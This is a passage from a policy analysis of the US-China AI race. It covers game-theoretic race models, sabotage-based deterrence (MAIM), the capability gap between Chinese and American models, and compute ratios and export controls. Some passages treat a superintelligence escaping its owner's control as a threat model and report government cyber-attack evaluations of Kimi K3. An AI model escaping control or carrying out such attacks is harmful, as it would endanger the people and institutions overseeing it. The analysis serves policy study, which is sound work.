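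If p and q are equal, no danger short of certain catastrophe justifies stopping alone. The catastrophe is just as likely whether or not the second state joins the race, so it may as well try to win. Someone can therefore believe that AI is extremely dangerous and want a joint pause, but still refuse a unilateral one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model, in which the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because coming second is so bad for them.

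If p is 90 percent and q is 20 percent, the game becomes chicken. A lone racer gets 8 and a lone pauser 1.6, while two racers get only 0.6 each, so each state wants the other to be the one that stops. A public vow never to slow down makes some sense here, because if a rival believes the vow, it does better by pausing. But the result is disastrous if both sides make the vow and keep it.

In many cases, people could agree on everything about China and still disagree about a pause because they differ over p and q, though their disagreement often seems to be about China. If the danger is "a hoax", as Trump put it, q is close to zero, and any unenforced pause will collapse. If q is one half, the same two governments with the same ambitions could keep a pause going. Nobody has measured either number, and the AI companies, campaigners and politicians who offer estimates all have something at stake.

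Whether a joint pause can hold also depends on M, the value of the pause. Amodei thinks AI's benefits are great, so a long pause would give up a lot, and M would be lower. With M at 5, the risk q must be at least 50 percent for a joint pause to hold without penalties. If a pause gave researchers time to make AI safe and both countries got the benefits later, M might be 8, and q would only need to be 20 percent.

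### The security dilemma and *The Manhattan Trap*

A stag hunt can fail even if both sides prefer to cooperate. Suppose Washington would like a joint pause but keeps racing in case Beijing refuses. Beijing sees the racing, cannot be sure of the motive and speeds up, which seems to confirm Washington's fears. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed it in a 1978 article.

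The missile race of the 1950s went much like this, partly because of Soviet boasting. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, recall that Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. The United States still built more than 1,000 by 1965.

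Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would also be a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They are responding to calls for an American crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence first. A congressional commission on China recommended something similar for AGI in 2024. For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman assume, as supporters of such a programme do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival.

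They also argue that a nuclear-armed rival that expected to end up at America's mercy would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or possibly even small nuclear ones. A system able to defeat a superpower would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control, and a race would leave less time to prevent that. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. An American victory might therefore destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

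In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A lone racer gets 2 and a state that holds back alone gets 0, if we read the payoff table in the order their argument requires. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability t, holding back is worth 10t and racing is worth 2t + 1(1 − t), so the state should hold back if t is greater than 1/9. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

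That conclusion depends on how bad winning the race would be. A government confident of controlling superintelligence might value sole possession at 15, which would turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument about war is stronger because it holds even if AI can be controlled. If an American project really could bring domination, China would have a motive to attack it however well it was going. People who expect a lead in AI to bring mainly faster growth or better software can reject the whole argument because they do not accept its premise.

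Katzke and Futerman also concede that racing can be rational despite a risk to all humanity. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. If a Chinese superintelligence would be just as bad for America as one that nobody controlled, Washington will go ahead. It would hold back if an agreement reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

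Much therefore depends on whether anyone else is racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the belief that others are racing among four assumptions people usually make when they argue that a country should try to reach AGI first. In a stag hunt, racing is a mistake if the rival is not racing. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, the United States could be in a race of its own making, though China could still join later. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

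The danger of misjudging a rival goes beyond AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

### Racing to the precipice

So far p and q have been fixed numbers, but the danger also depends on how careful the developers are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.

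If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Teams do not mind who wins when e is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, so that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Cutting corners to overtake therefore pays when

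s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e.

The leader can raise its safety level to D/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. A lower level would gain it nothing, since it is already winning. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses D/e or 1, whichever is smaller.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6, the follower could overtake it with a safety level of about 0.4. Overtaking would give the follower an expected payoff of 0.4, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win. With the same lead, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2 at the highest enmity, but could be completely safe if enmity fell to 0.2.

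The model expresses the lead as a fraction of the time a team would save by dropping all its precautions. If that would save 14 months, a seven-month lead would be 0.5. With enmity at its highest, the leader would then choose half the maximum level of safety. If all the precautions took only seven months, the leader could take them all and still finish first.

This supports Amodei's claim that a longer lead gives room for caution, but halving enmity allows the same increase in safety as doubling the lead. A policy meant to gain time for safety could even reduce it by raising enmity. To use invented numbers, if tighter export controls increased the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.33.

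Armstrong and his colleagues also looked at the number of teams and how much they know. The table applies their formulas to a case where enmity is highest and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
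| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are, because a team then cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. A team that sees a competitor just behind it knows exactly what it would gain. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

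The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but some safety work, such as making an AI follow instructions reliably, also improves the product. It also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, which later researchers changed.

### Luck, laggards and trust

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the trade-off between safety and speed but let luck affect who wins. In their model of two states, a small lead can make winning slightly more likely or nearly certain, depending on what they call the decisiveness of the race. If one state is ahead by 0.2 after subtracting its safety effort, it wins about 60 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 2, and about 98 percent at 20. When decisiveness becomes infinite, the leader follows the same rule as in *Racing to the Precipice*.

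A race is usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide it, because sacrificing a little safety is then more likely to win the race. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, a short lead could become more decisive, and both sides would have more reason to skip safety tests just when those tests mattered most.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify the finding about information, since openness is riskier than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive. If states can see each other's capabilities and discover that they are far apart, the laggard may give up and both can be careful. If they find that they are almost level, they may drop their precautions. Historical examples include the space race, where the launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close contest and set off a rush, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that know they are far behind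 mostly do not try to catch up.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) also study the laggard's position in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. They find that a laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, while a capable and very hostile one is willing to gamble. In the second case, the shared danger falls if the laggard draws level, because it no longer needs to gamble. This suggests that a bigger American lead does not always make things safer. A China seven months behind, with good engineers and a strong fear of losing, looks more like the laggard that gambles than the one that gives up.

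People in a laboratory game behave somewhat similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Governments have advisers and much more to lose than the participants, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how Beijing or Washington would act.

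Better safety technology does not solve the problem either. Stafford and his co-authors find that making the riskiest versions of a technology safer can encourage rivals who had been avoiding those versions to start using them. This may cancel the gain in safety or even reverse it.

The July paper by Fudenberg and Koh also accounts for how quickly each side notices that the other has stopped. If both notice instantly and are known to be rational, neither goes past the point where the danger of continuing equals the proportional gain in profit. For instance, if another month's work would add 3 percent to profits, both will have stopped by the time that month brings a 3 percent chance of disaster. But if they notice very slowly, both may keep racing until the disaster happens.

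Trust matters separately from detection. Each firm in the model may suspect that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, both race to disaster even if neither is a fanatic. With moderate trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is very fast.

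A laggard may also agree to stay out of a race if it gets something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when being first is highly valuable, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. It would also require the United States to share technology with China, roughly the opposite of its present policy.

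### Deterrence by sabotage

Racing can also become unattractive without an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the major powers may soon hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals could disable the project, for example with a cyberattack, and knowing this would deter any state from trying.

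The threat of sabotage lowers the expected payoff of racing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state that broke the pause alone got 8 instead of 6. Suppose sabotage succeeds with probability k and leaves that state with the loser's payoff of 2. Its expected payoff is then 8(1 − k) + 2k, or 8 − 6k. Once k reaches one third, this is no more than the 6 it would get by keeping to the pause. Sabotage could therefore deter a state even if most attempts failed.

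By its own account, the proposal describes a dynamic that may soon exist and does not call for attacks. It is presented as an alternative to two more aggressive ideas: seizing a monopoly through superintelligence, and destroying the world's AI chips to prevent a loss of control. Katzke and Futerman start from almost the same observation, that states would want to stop a rival's project by force, but they count it among the dangers of racing. Both views can be right, because a threat that usually prevents a race may lead to war when it fails.

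MAIM also works only if AI projects stay visible and vulnerable. A state that feared sabotage would spread out its data centres, bury them or keep them off the internet. The threat would then lose its force, and a government that saw its rival's defences improving might decide to strike while it still could. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, has set out changes he thinks the plan would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

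It is also hard to say what would trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI companies improve their models every few months, and no single training run has to look like a bid for dominance. States would end up sabotaging ordinary commercial products if the threshold were too low, and might make their threats too late if it were too high. MAIM might deter an openly declared superintelligence project, but it offers little help in deciding whether to pause after this year's model.

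### Companies, unequal beliefs and partial slowdowns

The simple game assumes that both racers are equally likely to win, but one of them is ahead. Suppose the United States would win 80 percent of races. If a race carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, its expected payoff is 6.72 for the United States and 2.88 for China. The United States therefore prefers racing to a joint pause, which is worth 6 to each country, even if it is certain that China would comply. China would much prefer the pause. With these numbers, the United States wants a pause only if the risk from a race is above about 29 percent. A pause that preserved the American lead might be worth more than 6 to the United States, but it would then be worth less to China.

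The two governments may also disagree about the risks. Suppose both risks are equal, and Washington puts them at 50 percent while Beijing puts them at 20 percent. Beijing will break a pause because it expects 8 from breaking it and 6 from keeping it. Washington can foresee this and will race too, although it would have kept the pause if Beijing had also put the risks at 50 percent. Assurances of good faith do not help, because the disagreement is about the technology. Exchanging testing methods, which Bessent mentioned before the November summit, could help more than a promise, provided that each side believed the other's results.

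Private companies, rather than states, build most of the models, and Anthropic has to worry about Google as well as China. A company counts the profits it would lose in a disaster but not most of the harm to everyone else, so it may accept risks that its government would not. A government that agreed to a pause would have to make its companies comply. But a government that wanted to race could find its companies slowing down for reasons such as lawsuits or models that do not work properly.

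Finally, a model in which rivals can only race or stop leaves out the speeds in between. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can choose any speed from zero to full and change it at any time. The danger depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of safety research, which advances at its own steady rate. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to the United States and China.

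The firms always race when the risk is low and always pace themselves when it is high. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research favours pacing but does not rule out a race. When the firms pace themselves, the follower always goes at full speed. The leader moves a certain distance beyond what is safe, then stops until either safety research or the follower catches up.

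A leader can sometimes pause alone until its rival catches up. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, its AI is three months of research beyond what is safe, and safety research moves at half the speed of AI research. Safety research would catch up in six months, one month before the rival. If it moved at a quarter of the speed of AI research, it would need a year, and the rival would catch up first. Both would then pause if the danger was still moderate, but race if AI had gone too far beyond what was safe.

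The models that firms have already built remain dangerous during the pause. Pacing also becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for some time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Delaying a model's public release creates such a hidden period, and could make rivals less willing to slow down unless outsiders can see what the company is using internally.

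## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The usual estimate is that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated that average for 2023 to 2025, when the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Estimates from 2026 range from less than two months to a year, mostly because people compare different models on different tests.

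### Turning scores into months

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To find the gap on a given day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and calculates how long it has been since the best American score was no higher. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.

For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 released on 25 July 2025 scored 145.26. It had caught up with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.03 and came out four months earlier, on 25 March. Four months is also the smallest gap that Epoch AI reports. Qwen3 still trailed OpenAI's o3, which came out on 16 April and scored 146.76. Measured from the release of o3, the first model that Qwen3 failed to match, the gap would be a little over three months.

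The gap then grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek released V3.2 in December, but they scored 145.05 and 144.60, no better than Qwen3 in July. By mid-December the same calculation gives a gap of nearly nine months. An estimate of the gap means little without its date, because one good release can halve it.

The gap can also look larger in points than in months. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been, on average, four months and eight points behind the best closed ones since January. Epoch AI also calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures probably differ because the best score rises in jumps. Just after a big American release, a Chinese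 developer can be far behind in points but only a few weeks further behind in time.

### The gap since 2023

The table shows how far behind the best Chinese models were at several dates. The first four rows use Epoch AI's scores. The fifth comes from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The last comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The rows are only roughly comparable because the tests differ.

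| Date | Chinese model | American level it had reached | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First to pass GPT-4 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14 months |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-mini (September 2024) | 4 months |
| July 2025 | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 4 months |
| Mid-December 2025 | No clear advance on Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | Almost 9 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
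| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | Best closed model 93 days earlier | 3 months |

Chinese developers made up most of the ground in 2024. Since then the gap has gone up and down without a clear trend.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, which alarmed investors. American markets lost about $1 trillion and Nvidia's shares briefly fell by 17 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first such models only four months earlier. R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, better than OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6) but worse than o1 (142.7), which had been out for five weeks.

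R1 showed that a Chinese developer could follow a new American method within months. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek also got close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But China had not caught up, and the gap did not keep shrinking. OpenAI released o3 that April, and no Chinese model passed it for the rest of the year.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely too sweeping, but they draw a useful comparison with the summer of 2026, when they think two newer Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

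### What government testers found

CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. In cyber operations it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. CAISI is not a disinterested judge, since it is part of the Commerce Department, which restricts Z.ai's business with American companies, but British testers got similar results.

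The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. According to The Decoder, the gap was four or five months on narrow tasks and about seven on simulated attacks against whole networks, which take many steps. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to 10 months.

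Other estimates for cyber fall in the same range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, which looked at tasks that AI models complete half the time and measured how long those tasks would take a human expert. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months, or one doubling, so they can handle tasks about half as long as closed models can.

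In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The figure comes from a separate Epoch AI index for cyber skills, although some news coverage has presented it as a gap in general intelligence. On Epoch AI's general index, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place that month (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

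### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, initially seemed to have caught up with American models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that within hours it became the first Chinese model to lead a popular coding leaderboard run by Arena. David Sacks argued that the news showed why America must not slow AI down with too much regulation.

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. That would put K3 roughly level with the second-best American model, but Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish.

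UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the release. The two institutes asked K3 to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never produced the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models averaged between steps 28 and 29.

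The institutes did not give the gap in months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the council's Chris McGuire interprets their results as a gap of about six months, and puts China six to eight months behind overall. The institutes' assessment covers only cyber skills, and they call it preliminary. They switched off the safeguards on the American models, so they compared what each side can build, not what customers can use.

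K3 was still good enough to be dangerous. It completed the whole network attack in one of 10 attempts, and it did not refuse to try. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, badly defended company networks by itself if someone first gave it access. Moonshot has since let anyone download it.

### Why the estimates differ

Most estimates compare public release dates, so they leave out models that American companies have finished but not released. In April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 54 on an index by the research firm Artificial Analysis, one point more than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. In a forum discussion, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant therefore put the gap at less than two months. Another replied that Anthropic already had a much stronger unreleased model, Mythos, in February, and that the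 true gap was about six months.

An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds two months to Epoch AI's seven-month estimate of the gap because Chinese developers seem to release their models sooner after finishing them than American developers do. The two months are the writer's own estimate, and they support the article's argument that America can slow down and stay ahead. Still, the article is right to count the time that finished models go unreleased.

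Many estimates of the gap compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is often a fair substitute for comparing countries, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But it can mislead by leaving out closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, or by including open-weight American ones. Raschka's list, for example, includes Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind the closed frontier in December, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

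Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, even unintentionally. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared results on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, with those on private ones. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models trailed American ones by four to six months on the public tests and eight to 10 months on the private ones. GLM-5.2, which came out after his comparison, was seven months behind on a private test of unusual machine-learning problems and a year behind on a private common-sense test made up of trick questions. But tuning cannot explain all of its success, because it also beat a two-month-old OpenAI model on an office-work exam that was too new for GLM-5.2 to have trained for.

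The gap also varies by skill. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 81 on tasks in a computer terminal, against 85 for Claude Opus 4.8, but only 13 against 26 on long programming tasks. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) ("Chinese models reduce the distance to the US to a historic low") reports these figures from Bloomberg Intelligence. In August, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* put Z.ai's next model more or less at the frontier on coding benchmarks where a model works through a task by itself. The gap may be hardly noticeable to a buyer who mainly wants code, but it would be big for someone planning a cyberattack on a large network.

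Bloomberg Intelligence also put the overall gap in June at 6 percent, the smallest on record, but CAISI found that month that GLM-5.2 was six months behind. A difference of a few points can take months to close when models are near the top of a test. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* reports that Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026 found the gap in performance had effectively closed, but a lag of months could remain for the same reason.

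Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated the gap at about four months in September, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Mozilla promotes open models and so has reason to welcome a small gap, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's figure for open-weight models in the first months of 2026.

### Whether the gap is growing towards nine months

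In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind American ones, because Washington is making it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have become better at preventing distillation.

Ahmed also gives November index scores from Artificial Analysis that seem to show a wide gap. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, which puts the American model 38 percent ahead. In June, Fable 5 scored about 17 percent higher than GLM-5.2. But Artificial Analysis changed how it calculates the index between June and November, so part of the apparent widening may come from the new method.

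Raschka's figure of 93 days appeared less than a week after Ahmed's article. The two can be reconciled because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 only a few weeks earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro could be three months behind by the usual calculation and still be far below the newest American model. If a Chinese developer matches Fable 5.2 in the spring of 2027, the gap will have been around five or six months. It would reach nine months only if no Chinese model matched Fable 5.2 before about August.

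The forecast may be right, but no measurement supports it yet. Restrictions on chips and data affect the next models a company trains, and those take months to appear. A nine-month gap would be only slightly longer than the one Epoch AI's scores imply for December 2025, which Chinese developers then partly closed.

### A range for late 2026

A reasonable estimate is that Chinese models trail American ones by four to eight months, counting only models that the public can use. Raschka's three months and the full year on the common-sense test fall outside that range, but Raschka's estimate came shortly after a strong Chinese release, and the full year comes from a single benchmark. ChinaTalk adds two months for models that American companies keep to themselves, which brings the gap to six to 10 months. Amodei, who can see at least one company's unreleased models, gives a similar estimate of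 six to 12 months.

The range of four to eight months describes how long Chinese developers have taken to reach a level that Americans had already shown to be possible, often with American models available to learn from. If the Americans stopped, Chinese developers would not necessarily catch up in that time. To take the lead, they would then have to move beyond the American level without anyone to follow.

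Nor do benchmark scores show how many copies of a model a country has enough chips to run.

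## The compute lead and what it rests on

America's lead over China is larger in chips than in models. Estimates of America's compute range from about five to 16 times China's. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times and considers this lead America's real advantage. Parrack works at Forethought, a research organisation, and starts from the view that pacing is a good idea on safety grounds.

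Even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. Suppose China spent half its compute on research and one American laboratory spent the same amount. The United States would then have 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else ((9 − 0.5) / 0.5). If three American laboratories each spent that much, it would have 15 times as much left.

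### Why chips count for so much

Developers need chips not only to train and run models but also for the many smaller experiments from which they learn how to build the next model. In Epoch AI's view, the main lesson of the past decade is that more compute makes better models. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Good researchers can only partly make up for a shortage of chips, because they need chips to test their ideas. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* (2025) modelled a case in which AI systems increased the supply of excellent researchers a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, and research went only 25 times faster. That is a model's output, but company budgets also suggest that chips are the scarcer input, since OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. Qian points out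 in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China has plenty of electricity but is short of advanced chips and memory.

### Why the ratios disagree

The AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis with almost the same shares. The highest common estimate, 16 to one, comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes it as a comparison of the top laboratories. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and warns about AI risks, uses the same ratio to compare the two countries. The table uses ChinaTalk's description because it is more specific.

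| Source | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (for 2024) | National shares of advanced AI chips, smuggled ones included | 5 to 1 |
| Federal Reserve, cited by Just Security (2025) | National shares of high-end AI computing capacity | 5.3 to 1 |
| Astral Codex Ten (2025) | Total calculations per second on each side | 10 to 1 |
| Parrack (2026) | National AI compute | 9 to 1 |
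| Parrack (2026) | One leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart | 3.5 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress, described by ChinaTalk (2026) | Top laboratories, including chips that Chinese ones rent abroad | 16 to 1 |

The estimates differ partly because the lower national figures are older, and American companies have since spent heavily on data centres. The AI Futures Project expected the shares to stay about the same until 2027, which now looks too cautious.

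The size of the lead also depends on whether one compares countries or companies. By the AI Futures Project's figures, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent, a ratio of 15 to one in a year when the ratio between the United States and China was five to one. The company ratio also varies greatly with the pair chosen, and Parrack's is 3.5 to one.

Rented chips also cause confusion. If a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, a count by location assigns them to Malaysia, while a count by user assigns them to China. The Institute for Progress includes rented chips in its count for Chinese laboratories, so its ratio would be even higher if it counted only the chips they own.

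Finally, chips differ in quality. In 2025 Huawei's best server system needed about twice as much silicon as Nvidia's for the same performance, so counting silicon would overstate China's share. Astral Codex Ten avoids this by counting calculations per second, but that measure leaves out how fast chips can exchange data, which also affects how useful they are for AI.

### Turning a ratio into months

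To convert a compute ratio into a lead in time, one needs to know how quickly effective compute grows. Effective compute is the computing power a developer has, multiplied by how much its software gets out of each chip. If the leader has R times as much as the follower, and the follower's effective compute multiplies by g each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when gᵗ = R. Taking logarithms gives:

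lead in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

The Institute for Progress estimates that a compute ratio of 16 to one should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. This implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, since ln(16)/ln(13) is about 1.08 years, or 13 months. Effective compute would grow at that rate if, for example, each year the stock of chips doubled and better software made each chip 6.5 times as productive.

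A growth rate of 13 is plausible but uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. The forum post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* considers a much higher rate for developers catching up to a level others have already reached. One commenter on the post finds 16 to 26 reasonable, though perhaps slightly high. These figures cover software alone, so growth in the number of chips would raise the rate further.

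The table shows the lead in months for several ratios and growth rates.

| Compute ratio | Growth of 5 times a year | 13 times | 30 times | 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 to 1 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 to 1 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 16 to 1 | 21 | 13 | 10 | 8 |

The dispute over ratios matters less than it seems, because at a growth rate of 13 times a year, doubling the ratio adds only about three months to the lead. The difference between nine to one and 16 to one adds less than that. This also explains why Parrack can describe a multiyear lead in compute when the lead in models is only months. If China's stock of chips doubled every year, it would take a little over three years to reach the present American stock, but software would improve in the meantime.

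The formula assumes that both sides have equally good software, devote the same share of their chips to research and keep growing at the same rate. At a growth rate of 13, the two largest ratios imply a lead of ten to 13 months, which is longer than the measured gap of four to eight months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation lets China recover about six and a half of the 13 months, which leaves a lead of about six and a half months, within the measured range. The highest growth rates may already include some help from distillation, so a lead calculated from them may not be the one China would face without it.

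### Export controls and their gaps

The American lead in compute depends heavily on export controls. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the world's best AI chips, using equipment from the United States and its allies. That gives Washington a say in who can buy the chips, and since 2022 Washington has barred TSMC from selling advanced ones to China.

The controls have had gaps from the start. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, an article he wrote in 2025 while at RAND, lists the main failures. The first rules contained errors that let Nvidia sell China slightly modified chips, on which DeepSeek built its early success. When plans to restrict fast memory leaked in July 2024, five months before the rule appeared, Chinese companies bought enough to last the next few years. The largest gap was at TSMC, where a front company ordered about three million dies, the pieces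 of silicon that carry a chip's circuits, and passed them to Huawei. Heim estimates that the dies gave China as much computing power as a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, while estimates of smuggling at the time were typically in the tens of thousands of chips.

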